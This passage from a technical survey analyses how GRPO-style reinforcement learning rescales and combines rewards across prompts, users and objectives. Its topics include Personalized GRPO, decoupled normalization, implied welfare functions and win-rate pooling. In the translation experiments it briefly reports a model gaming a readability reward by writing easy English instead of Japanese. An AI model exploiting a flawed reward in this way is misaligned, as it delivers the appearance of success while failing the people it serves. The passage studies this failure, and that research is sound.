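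This is an improvement if the user doesn't mind which response they get to the first prompt, because GRPO would inflate trivial differences there. But the spread may also be small because the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones on that topic, or because the model has so far written eight similar answers. The prompt then loses influence for reasons unrelated to what the user cares about.

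Wang and colleagues instead want to stop GRPO from favouring majority preferences. They describe a majority whose rewards average 0.8 and a minority whose rewards average 0.3, and object that GRPO compares both with the mean of the generated batch. But in their description of GRPO, each group of responses belongs to one user and one prompt, so GRPO compares a minority user's response only with other responses for that user, and the majority's average has no effect.

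The numerical example in Wang and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. Three clusters of users accept 90%, 10% and 50% of responses, and a response earns 1 if accepted and 0 if not. Under GRPO, the average absolute advantage is 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so the third cluster has more influence on training. Wang and colleagues say their method, personalized GRPO, corrects this. But it gives the same averages if every prompt in a cluster has the same acceptance rate, because the cluster's history then has the same mean and standard deviation as a large group of new responses.

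The methods differ only when prompts within a cluster differ, and the change is not always in the direction that Wang and colleagues want. The square of σ_p is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' means. Consider one cluster that accepts 90% of responses to half its prompts and 10% to the other half, and another that accepts 50% on every prompt:

| | Mixed cluster | Uniform cluster |
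|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within each prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation over the whole history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage one standard deviation above the group mean, GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| The same, Personalized GRPO without the added term | 0.6 | 1 |

Personalized GRPO gives the mixed cluster less influence because some of its prompts are easy and others are hard. This is the same pooling problem as in the cooking and abortion example. Averaging the within-prompt variances, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, would give both clusters an advantage of 1.

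### Whether the added term changes what the model learns

Wang and colleagues describe the added term, (μ_G − μ_p)/σ_p, as a progress signal, because it is positive when a group's average reward is above the cluster's past average. It shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Whether it affects training on average depends on how training uses the advantages.

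In each update, the developer multiplies a response's advantage by the direction of parameter change that makes that response more likely. These directions average to zero over everything the model might write, because one response can become more likely only if others become less likely. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, a standard result that Bay and Yearick (2026) restate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

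The historical mean μ_p is close to such a constant, because after thousands of rewards a new one barely changes it. The group mean μ_G isn't quite a constant, because each of the n responses' rewards has weight 1/n in it. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean multiplies the expected update by (n − 1)/n. The added term restores the missing 1/n, which points in the same direction. With eight responses, the term makes the expected update 8/7 as large, which a developer could also achieve by raising the learning rate.

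Personalized GRPO does change individual updates. Suppose all eight responses earn 0.9, while μ_p is 0.5 and σ_p is 0.2. GRPO gives each response an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, while Personalized GRPO gives each an advantage of 2. The positive advantages help if the model sometimes writes worse responses that the sample missed. If all the model's responses earn 0.9, including those not sampled, the update only makes the model more likely to repeat these eight, until later samples push it elsewhere.

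The cancellation also fails if the developer divides each response's contribution by its length, as the training formula in Wang and colleagues' paper does. A short response then gets a bigger push per word than a long one, so a positive added term makes the model's answers shorter on average, and a negative one makes them longer. The model would learn to write shorter answers on prompts where a cluster's rewards are usually high and longer answers where they are usually low, even if the user doesn't care about length. This can't matter much when the answer is a single letter, but it could when the model writes reviews.

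GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of a response, could also disrupt the cancellation. But Wang and colleagues found that clipping almost never took effect in their runs.

### Predicting the next film

The main test uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings from some 6,000 people. The model sees a user's age group, gender, occupation and recent films, and picks which of four candidate films the user watched next. The correct film earns 1, and an answer in the right format earns another 0.1. The clusters are based on age, gender and occupation, so people in the same cluster don't necessarily have similar tastes.

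Wang and colleagues compared four methods. Stratified GRPO sorts sampled responses into subsets and normalizes within each.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.719 | 0.125 |
| Stratified GRPO | 0.737 | 0.112 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 0.753 | 0.232 |
| Personalized GRPO | 0.757 | 0.113 |

Personalized GRPO has the highest accuracy, but it is only 0.4 points ahead of Variational Preference Learning. For a difference that small to be statistically significant at the 5% level, each model would need to be tested on about 90,000 questions if the two were given separate samples, and fewer if they were given the same questions. The two methods differ more in the gap, which is twice as wide under Variational Preference Learning. Stratified GRPO has about the same gap as Personalized GRPO but is two points less accurate.

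Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clusters and replaced some users' cluster labels with random ones:

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.719 | 0.125 |
| Personalized GRPO, 1 cluster | 0.730 | 0.101 |
| 5 clusters | 0.752 | 0.085 |
| 10 clusters | 0.757 | 0.113 |
| 20 clusters | 0.757 | 0.069 |
| 25 clusters | 0.761 | 0.094 |
| 50 clusters | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| 10 clusters, half the labels random | 0.743 | 0.120 |
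| 10 clusters, all labels random | 0.720 | 0.184 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the labels become more random, which is good evidence that the clusters matter. But even with a single cluster, where normalization isn't personalized, the method gains 1.1 of the 3.8 points, so that part of the improvement comes from replacing per-prompt statistics with a history. With 50 clusters, the gap is more than double the gap under GRPO, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such small clusters have too little data.

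The two runs without meaningful clusters show how noisy the results are. If all labels are random, every cluster is a random sample of users with about the same mean and standard deviation, so training should work almost exactly as it does with one cluster. Yet the two runs have gaps of 0.184 and 0.101. If the gap can vary by 0.08 between nearly identical methods, the reduction from 0.125 under GRPO to 0.113 with ten clusters could easily be noise. The 3.8-point gain in accuracy is more convincing, since the two runs differ by only one point in accuracy.

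The main text gives lower accuracies for what looks like the same test with the same model, Qwen3-8B: 65.8% for Personalized GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO. The two sets of figures probably come from different training runs or test questions. The higher figures could instead be total rewards, which include 0.1 for format. Adding 0.1 to Personalized GRPO's 0.658 gives 0.758, close to the reported 0.757. But adding it to GRPO's 0.638 gives 0.738, which would match the reported 0.719 only if about a fifth of its answers were in the wrong format. Personalized GRPO scores higher in both sets, by 2.0 points in the main text and 3.8 points in the higher figures.

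The method's lead was usually smaller when the model had to write text. Qwen3-8B's score on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference, rose from 0.608 to 0.627 on synthetic music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 on book reviews and from 0.434 to 0.465 on song descriptions. Two language models used as judges chose the method's book reviews over GRPO's in 67% to 75% of comparisons, but its song descriptions in only 50% to 56%. For the book reviews, the clusters were the star ratings, so everyone who gave a book two stars, for example, formed one "preference group".

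### What separate outputs leave untested

These experiments can't show whether a historical reference set gives people a fair say over a shared response, because each user gets their own response. Multiplying all of one user's rewards by 10 doesn't change which response is best for that user. A model that could serve every user perfectly would therefore give the same responses however much weight training gave each user.

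The weights matter in practice because users share the model's parameters and training time, and because developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Doubling σ_p halves a cluster's rewards relative to this penalty, so the model stays closer to its original answers for those users. This disadvantages them, but less than if several people's rewards applied to one response, where other users' preferences could override theirs.

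The MovieLens rewards also share a common unit before any rescaling, since the right film earns 1 for every user. The experiment therefore tests whether rescaling helps a model learn, not whether it makes incomparable rewards comparable.

### Old responses in the history

The history gives every past reward equal weight, including those for responses from much earlier versions of the model. Suppose the rewards for two clusters' current responses both have a standard deviation of 0.1. One cluster's average reward has stayed at 0.3 throughout training, while the other's has risen steadily from 0.3 to 0.7. The standard deviation over the full history is 0.1 for the first cluster but about 0.15 for the second, because the second's history also includes the rise in its average. The same difference in reward therefore counts about 35% less for the second cluster.

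Normalizing by a cluster's history reduces its weight when its rewards change in either direction. A cluster whose rewards had fallen from 0.7 to 0.3 would lose as much weight as one whose rewards had risen by the same amount. This weakens the argument that the method directs training towards users whom the model still serves badly.

Early failures can have an even larger effect. If 5% of a cluster's history consists of garbled responses that scored a full point below the rest, the standard deviation of its rewards rises from 0.1 to 0.24, and its weight falls by more than half. The model may have stopped writing such responses long ago, but like the doomsday action, they still affect its training without being chosen, though in this case the effect fades as new rewards accumulate.

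A long history should at least dampen the endless alternation that Ecoffet and Lehman found when the current policy determines the weights, because each new batch changes the average less than the one before. A developer could reduce the drift by discounting older rewards, but the weights would then respond faster to the current policy. Only a reference set fixed before training avoids both problems, but it may contain few responses like those the trained model will write.

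### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Researchers also disagree about whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation, even with a single reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect responses progressively longer, and introduced Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by response length. REINFORCE++, another 2025 method, still divides by a standard deviation but calculates it over the whole batch of prompts in a training step.

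In the example with spreads of 0.02 and 0.3, all of these alternatives weight the prompts in a ratio of 1 to 15, as Personalized GRPO does. Within one cluster, only GRPO's per-prompt division changes the prompts' relative weights. Personalized GRPO differs from Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE++ in how it weights one cluster against another, so comparing it with either of them would have isolated the benefit of clusters better than comparing it with GRPO does. The run with a single cluster comes closest to such a comparison.

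Critics of GRPO disagree about which prompts the division favours. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, it gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than prompts the model gets right half the time. Wang and colleagues object that prompts with moderate success rates dominate. Bay and Yearick's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards reconciles the two. They prove that the update for a prompt equals a single number times the difference between the average directions for right and wrong responses. With eight responses, that number is:

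| Correct responses | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A group split evenly between correct and incorrect responses has the most influence under both methods. It counts 1.5 times as much as a group with one correct response under GRPO, and 2.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives extreme prompts more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does, but it still gives moderate prompts more weight than they would have if every prompt received an equal update.

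Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect from an existing model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. Problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the training signal under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. GRPO raised the hardest quarter of problems to an average success rate of 99%, against 88% for Dr. GRPO. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so, unlike in a language model, progress on one couldn't help or harm another.

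Dividing by a group's standard deviation is riskier with graded rewards than with right-or-wrong ones, because the standard deviation can then be arbitrarily small. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit. When a film's reward was the fraction of repliers who had suggested it, the division could give a film suggested by one of 40 people the same advantage as a film suggested by all 40. One such run became unstable after about 850 steps, but another, with a limit on list length, trained normally.

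With right-or-wrong rewards, Li and colleagues found that per-group division worked slightly better than division over the batch for their smallest model, which has two billion parameters. It found 22.5% of the suggested films with per-group division and 21.8% with division over the batch. The choice made no clear difference for larger models.

Other work from 2026 finds problems that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't solve or makes worse. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers groups that contain at least one right and one wrong response, the only ones GRPO can learn from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, any such group of eight has a success rate of at least 12.5%, so the group mean makes the problem look easier than it is. The division rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

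*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on the other sampled responses, such as a bonus for variety. In a group of two, dividing rewards by the group's spread preserves only the ranking of the responses, as in any reference set with two options. In larger groups, the division shifted the mix of answers the model settled on by as much as 19 percentage points, and the shift rose and fell with group size. The researchers therefore left the division out. Li and colleagues kept it but made their rewards right-or-wrong so that no group's spread could become too small.

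## One response for many people: rescaling each person's reward over the sampled responses

In Personalized GRPO, each user gets their own response, so the weights mainly affect how well the model learns to serve each user. When everyone gets the same response, the weights can also determine whose preferences that response follows. To train a model to give such a shared response, a developer can score every sampled response with a separate reward model for each person, then combine the scores into one advantage per response. Most published experiments use objectives such as accuracy and brevity instead of people, so the formulas are the same but not all the findings carry over.

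### Adding before or after normalizing

Let rᵢⱼ be person i's reward for response j. The usual method adds first. It gives response j a total Rⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ and then computes the GRPO advantage from the totals:

(Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R).

This division scales everyone's contribution by the same factor, so a person whose rewards vary more still has more influence. The alternative is to normalize first:

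Aⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ).

Each person's weight is now 1/sᵢ, and the reference set is the group of responses sampled for this prompt.

*MO-GRPO*, which normalizes each person's rewards before adding them, measures influence by the correlation between a person's rewards and the final advantages. Suppose two people's rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5. With many sampled responses, adding first gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, while normalizing first makes both 0.71. But normalizing first doesn't always make the correlations equal. If two of three people have identical rewards and the third person's are uncorrelated with theirs, the correlations are 0.89 for each of the pair and 0.45 for the third, because the pair's identical rewards add together.

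Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose the same step in *GDPO* and call it Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. They also normalize the final advantages over the whole batch, which doesn't change people's relative weights. Another method shares the abbreviation GDPO, so "decoupled normalization" is a clearer name.

Their main argument is that adding the rewards before normalizing them discards information. Suppose two people each give yes-or-no rewards to a group of two responses. The second response might satisfy one more person than the first, or two more. Adding first gives the same advantages in both cases, because it divides by the gap between the totals. Normalizing first makes the advantages twice as large when both people prefer the second response as when only one does.

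Liu and colleagues also claim that normalizing each reward before adding them can give the model a signal when the totals are equal. In their example, one reward is 1, 1 and 0 for three responses and the other is 0, 0 and 1. But these rewards are exact opposites with the same standard deviation, so they still cancel after normalization, and the model learns nothing under either method from two people who disagree completely.

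Near-complete disagreement causes more trouble if the developer adds the rewards before normalizing them. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposed rewards can leave the totals almost constant, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. Normalizing each reward separately prevents this within each group. But if the same two people disagree about nearly every prompt, the combined advantages are small throughout the batch, and the final batch normalization magnifies the noise again.

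### Experiments with objectives in place of people

In the simplest experiment in *MO-GRPO*, an agent repeatedly chooses among 50 options, each with three noisy rewards. The noise has standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also includes a small negative multiple of the first. Normalizing each reward before adding them improved all three, while adding them before normalizing improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

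All three rewards have the same best option on average, so the experiment shows how normalization handles noise but not how it resolves conflicts between rewards. Noise widens a reward's spread, so normalization gives that reward less weight. This helps the agent learn, but if each reward represented a person, anyone whose preferences the developer had measured badly would count for less.

The translation experiments involved a conflict between rewards for accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate from English to Japanese, adding the rewards before normalizing them raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Normalizing each reward before adding them gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.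 A language model judge that was not used in training preferred these translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% when the rewards were added first.

The same model's translations into Chinese were often not in Chinese:

| Training method | Not in Chinese | Not in Chinese, with a penalty for other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO (adding first) | 68.7% | 1.2% |
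| Dr. GRPO (adding first, no division) | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO (normalizing first) | 5.6% | 0.6% |

With the penalty, the judge also preferred MO-GRPO and GRPO at similar rates, 74% and 72%. Much of the original failure therefore came from a readability score that rewarded the wrong language.

In a third task, one reward model tended to favour long answers and another reward favoured answers close to a reference length. Normalizing first barely changed the Qwen model's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 and from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers think a model should stay near its original behaviour when two important objectives conflict. If the rewards came from people who disagreed, the untrained model's behaviour would then decide the outcome.

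Liu and colleagues tested decoupled normalization on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They sampled 16 responses per problem and trained for 500 steps. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Adding first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
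| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, normalizing first reduced the share of overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one.

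Normalizing the rewards before adding them also worked better when a model had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly when the rewards were normalized first, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% when they were added first. When the rewards were added without any division, the model formatted none of its answers correctly.

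With separate rewards for passing tests, staying short and running without errors, the two methods passed about equally many tests on programming problems. Normalizing first produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks. On one benchmark, errors fell from 20.3% to 18.8%.

Developers can still assign explicit weights after normalizing, but these may have little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses from the 7B model changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to length being much easier to get right than mathematics. Normalization may also contribute by magnifying rare failures. If one response in 16 is too long, its length advantage is about −3.9, or −1.9 with the weight halved, while a correct answer in an evenly split group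 gets +1. But this magnification can't be the whole explanation, because adding the rewards before normalizing was just as insensitive to the weight.

They solved this by awarding the point for length only if the answer was also correct. With decoupled normalization, this raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This is a reasonable way to rank objectives, but applied to people, it would count one person's satisfaction only once another person is satisfied.

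Some of these findings should also hold when the rewards represent people. Raw spread affects a reward's influence through arithmetic, whatever the reward represents, and a model can exploit a flawed reward for a person just as it can one for readability. But the experiments can't show that equal weights are fair. An outside judge can assess a translation's balance between accuracy and readability by considering its purpose, but a group of people with conflicting preferences has no such judge. The experiments also combine only two or three rewards, while a developer might have to combine hundreds.

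In another translation experiment, *MO-GRPO* normalized each reward throughout training with a fixed mean and standard deviation calculated on an older dataset. This also prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy for readability, and performed only slightly worse than normalizing within each group. The paper concludes that using a reasonable scale matters more than computing it per group, but warns that a fixed scale can make training unstable when the statistics differ between datasets.

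### How the model's own responses set the weights

Suppose each person is either satisfied with a response, which earns 1, or not, which earns 0. If a share q of the model's responses satisfy someone, the variance of their rewards is q(1 − q). In a large group, their weight is therefore

1/√(q(1 − q)),

which is 2 at q = 0.5, 3.3 at q = 0.1 and 10 at q = 0.01.

Suppose Gita likes the first two of four responses, Hugo likes only the third and Ines likes only the fourth. Every response satisfies exactly one person, so adding their rewards before normalizing gives no response an advantage. Normalizing each person's rewards before adding them gives a total of −0.15 to each of the two responses Gita likes and +0.15 to each of the other two. Gita has less weight because the model already produces what she likes more often than what Hugo or Ines likes.

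These weights change during training even if nobody's preferences do. As the share of responses that satisfy someone rises from 1% to 10%, their weight falls by two thirds. Two developers with identical reward models but different starting models would also give the same people different weights. In training curves from *SAW* (2026), the standard deviation of a correctness reward, relative to its mean, fell almost to zero early in training, while that of a format reward stayed much higher. Weights that a developer sets from the first batch can therefore soon be out of date.

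The formula is symmetric, so it doesn't consistently give more weight to people the model serves badly. Someone satisfied 99% of the time gets a weight of 10, the same as someone satisfied 1% of the time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, try to correct this for objectives. They show that after decoupled normalization, a format reward already near its maximum can make a less correct response score higher than a more correct one. Their method multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's batch average, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1, and γ sets how strong the discount is. With yes-or-no rewards, γ = 1 and the same q on every prompt, the weight becomes √((1 − q)/q). This is about 10 at q = 0.01, 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.1 at q = 0.99, so the method does favour the least satisfied people.

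In mathematics, the method gave higher accuracy than decoupled normalization in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each configuration was trained only once. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that distance from the maximum doesn't show how much improvement is possible. A person whom almost no response could satisfy would keep a high weight throughout training.

### The welfare function behind the weights

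Although the weights keep changing, they follow from a fixed objective. In a very large group, the group mean of person i's rewards is simply qᵢ. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected update, as with any constant. What remains is the reward divided by √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)). On average, an undivided yes-or-no reward moves the model in the direction that increases qᵢ fastest, written ∇qᵢ. The expected update for everyone together is therefore

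Σᵢ ∇qᵢ / √(qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)).

The derivative of 2·arcsin(√q) is 1/√(q(1 − q)), so by the chain rule this update is the gradient of

Σᵢ 2·arcsin(√qᵢ).

Economists call such a formula a social welfare function because it combines how well each person fares into one number for the group. So normalizing first commits the developer to a particular welfare function, perhaps without their noticing.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this objective for a single yes-or-no reward, where q is the chance of a correct answer. They see no reason to prefer it to maximizing q. They note that for a sufficiently flexible model the choice doesn't change the best result, because any increasing function of q is highest when the model is always right. But when several people disagree, no response satisfies everyone, and different functions can have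 different best results.

Suppose 40% of people want answer X, 30% want Y and 30% want Z, and each person is satisfied only by their own answer. If the model can learn any mixture of the three, the best mixture for each objective is:

| Objective to maximize | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of q | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of 2·arcsin(√q), very large groups | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Sum of log(q) | 40% | 30% | 30% |

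Normalizing over very large groups gives the two smaller camps some responses, but much less than their share of the population. Davis and Recht show that the logarithm also corresponds to a simple training method: sampling responses, keeping the correct ones and training the model to imitate them. Applying that method to each person separately would train the model toward a proportional mixture.

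With only two camps, normalizing first does not protect the smaller one. If a share q of responses satisfies one camp, the remaining 1 − q satisfies the other, so everyone has the same weight whatever the mix of responses. The larger camp therefore always has more total weight, and the model ends up giving only that camp's answer.

Developers who want answers in proportion to people's opinions sometimes penalize a response for repeating others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tested this on survey questions with two responses per question. GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, which raised the squared difference between its answers and the human distribution from 0.20 to 0.49. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the cause was subtracting the group mean. When a response's reward depends on the others in its group, subtracting the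 mean favours responses that lower the others' rewards. A corrected method that credits each response with its effect on the whole group reduced the difference to 0.08.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort what a model learns about uncertain outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random events. The models became extremely overconfident when trained with the division but stayed well calibrated without it.

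### Small groups and constant rewards

Developers usually sample far fewer responses than the arcsine formula assumes. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for small groups, which implies these average weights:

| Share of responses that satisfy the person | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
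| 1% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

With groups of two, everyone has the same weight whatever their q, so the objective is the plain sum of q. With groups of eight, a person satisfied 1% of the time has only 1.4 times the weight of someone satisfied half the time, instead of five times. This is too little to help the smaller camps in the example above, so the best mixture is again 100% X. The number of responses per prompt, which a developer may choose to save computing time, therefore affects how much protection minorities get.

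A person's influence can vary widely between groups, which these averages don't show. If all the responses in a group satisfy someone, or none do, the standard deviation of that person's rewards is zero and they have no influence over that group. According to Bay and Yearick, this happens with probability qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ in a group of n. For someone satisfied 1% of the time, the probability is 92% for groups of eight and 53% for groups of 64. When one of eight responses does satisfy them, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6 from their reward alone.

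Bay and Yearick calculate that a person satisfied half the time needs groups of 11 responses to get 95% of the weight that the large-group formula assigns. A person satisfied 5% of the time needs groups of 69 to reach the same percentage. With groups of eight, 44% of the mathematics problems they analysed would produce no signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none, mostly because the model had always or never solved them.

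When the standard deviation is zero, Wang, Chen and colleagues set the normalized reward to zero, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that programs typically skip the prompt. Skipping is harmless with one reward, but with several people it would discard everyone else's preferences on that prompt because one person's rewards were all equal. It is better to set only that person's contribution to zero.

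A constant reward can mean that the person doesn't care which response they get, in which case they lose nothing by having no influence, or that the model never writes anything they like. In the second case, the large-group formula gives the person more weight as q approaches zero, but none at zero. Dividing by a different scale wouldn't help, because every response's reward equals the group mean and the difference is always zero. The developer has to get the model to produce different responses, for example by sampling more of them or starting from a more varied model.

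Graded rewards are rarely exactly constant, so normalization can magnify tiny differences between them. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers gave language-model agents a small reward at each step that depended on their predictions. They varied the reward's coefficient tenfold, but normalization cancelled it, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9. Training collapsed at every setting. The small constant that programmers add to the denominator suppresses tiny differences only if it is large compared with them.

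Even ordinary rewards give unstable weights in small groups. If a person's rewards follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from eight responses is typically off by about 25%, compared with about 9% for 64 responses. These errors partly average out over many prompts. *MO-GRPO* found almost the same translation accuracy and readability with two, four and six responses per prompt. With two responses, normalization keeps only which response scored higher on each reward, so this result suggests that translation quality didn't depend much on measuring how much higher it scored.

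### Replacing the sum

Two systems from 2026 rescale rewards within each prompt but then combine them in other ways. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, don't train the model at all. They generate several candidate responses, score them with three reward models and adjust each model's scores by a shift and a stretch calculated for that prompt. They then combine the scores using

−(1/γ) log( (1/M) Σₘ exp(−γvₘ) ),

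where M is the number of reward models and vₘ is the score from model m after a penalty for uncertainty. When γ is close to zero this is the average score, and as γ grows it approaches the lowest. Compared with choosing the response with the best average, the basic version did better on 278 prompts, tied on 173 and did worse on 49. However, the three reward models used to choose the responses also measured the improvement.

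A worst-case rule like this depends on the zero point of each person's scale as well as its unit. Suppose response P scores 1 for Ana and −0.5 for Ben, while Q scores −0.4 for Ana and 0.6 for Ben. P's lowest score is −0.5 and Q's is −0.4, so Q wins. If the developer sets each person's average to zero, adding a response that Ben hates raises his scores for both P and Q. Suppose they rise by 0.2 and the units stay the same. P's lowest score is then −0.3 and Q's is still −0.4, so P wins. If the rule summed the scores instead, the shift would add 0.2 to both totals and leave the ranking of P and Q unchanged.

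The other system, *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), comes from a ByteDance team that trains a model to select and order the items on a shopping page. For each request, the model generates a group of possible pages, and reward models predict each page's clicks, orders, sales and repeat purchases. The team rescales each objective within the group so that the worst page scores 0 and the best scores 1, then raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001. If all the pages are equal on an objective, they all get 0.0001, so that objective doesn't affect their ranking. The team combines the four scores with a weighted geometric mean, raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. It then standardizes the combined score within the group and adds a separately standardized reward for business preferences, such as variety.

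The geometric mean stops a page from making up for a very low score on one objective with high scores on the others. But the lowest score belongs to whichever page happens to be worst in the group. Suppose all four weights are equal and other pages in the group fix the ends of the first three scales. Page P is the best on those three objectives and the worst on the fourth, while Q is halfway up all four scales. Page R matches Q on the first three objectives but is even worse than P on the fourth:

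| Page | First three objectives | Fourth objective, without R | Combined score, without R | Fourth objective, with R | Combined score, with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| R | 0.5 | – | – | 0.0001 | 0.06 |

Q is at least as good as R on every objective, so nobody would choose R. But if the model generates R, P overtakes Q and training favours P more strongly.

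## How the alternatives are counted: duplicates, win rates and random policies

If the model had generated a second page identical to R, the scores in the last example wouldn't have changed, because a copy doesn't change the range. Most other ways of scoring responses depend on the measure, which is the probability or count attached to each response. Without a fixed prior like the one Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use, a developer may count every sampled response once. An answer that the model writes in ten slightly different ways then gets ten times the weight of an answer it writes only once.

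Ana scores A, B and D at 10, 0 and 5, while Ben scores them at 0, 1 and −3. With one copy of each in the set, variance normalization makes one of Ben's points worth 2.4 of Ana's. If the model writes A and B once each but paraphrases D ten times, Ben's mean falls from −0.67 to −2.4, and one of his points is worth only 1.5 of Ana's, even though the paraphrases add no information about either person. Under range normalization, one of his points is worth 2.5 of hers in both cases.

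### Win rates against a pool

How the alternatives are counted matters most when a person's score for a response is its win rate, which is the chance that they prefer it to a response drawn at random from some pool. A tie counts as half a win, and drawing the same response counts as a tie. Poddar and colleagues used scores of this kind for their simulated users.

Suppose Ana prefers A to C to B, and Ben prefers B to A to C. Nobody would choose C, because both of them prefer A. In a pool with equal numbers of A and B, Ana's score for A is 0.75, since half the draws are ties and half are wins, and her score for B is 0.25. Ben's scores are the reverse. Adding C to the pool breaks the tie:

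| Pool | Ana's gap in favour of A | Ben's gap in favour of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.67 | 0.33 | A wins |
| 80% C, 10% A, 10% B | 0.90 | 0.10 | A wins |

The gap between two responses is half their combined share of the pool, plus the share of all responses the person ranks between them. Ana ranks C between A and B but Ben does not, so each added copy of C widens the gap between A and B for Ana and narrows it for Ben.

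It makes no difference here whether Ben finds C slightly worse than A or unbearable. Under range normalization, that does matter, but the number of copies doesn't.

Now we add option E, which Ben ranks between B and A and Ana ranks last. A wins if the pool contains more copies of C than of E, and B wins if it contains more copies of E than of C. Anyone who can add paraphrases to the pool can therefore pick the winner without changing anyone's opinion of the responses.

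Dividing these scores by their standard deviation wouldn't help. For anyone who ranks all the responses without ties, win rates average 0.5 over the pool, and their variance depends only on each response's share of the pool. When C makes up 80% of the pool, Ana's and Ben's win rates both have a standard deviation of about 0.20. Ana and Ben therefore have equal say by the standard of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, yet Ana's gap between A and B is nine times Ben's.

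### The Borda count in pooled reward learning

Averaging everyone's win rates gives the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite of m candidates, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. The points a candidate gets from a voter equal the number of candidates that voter ranks below it, so points order the candidates in the same way as win rates against a pool with one copy of each.

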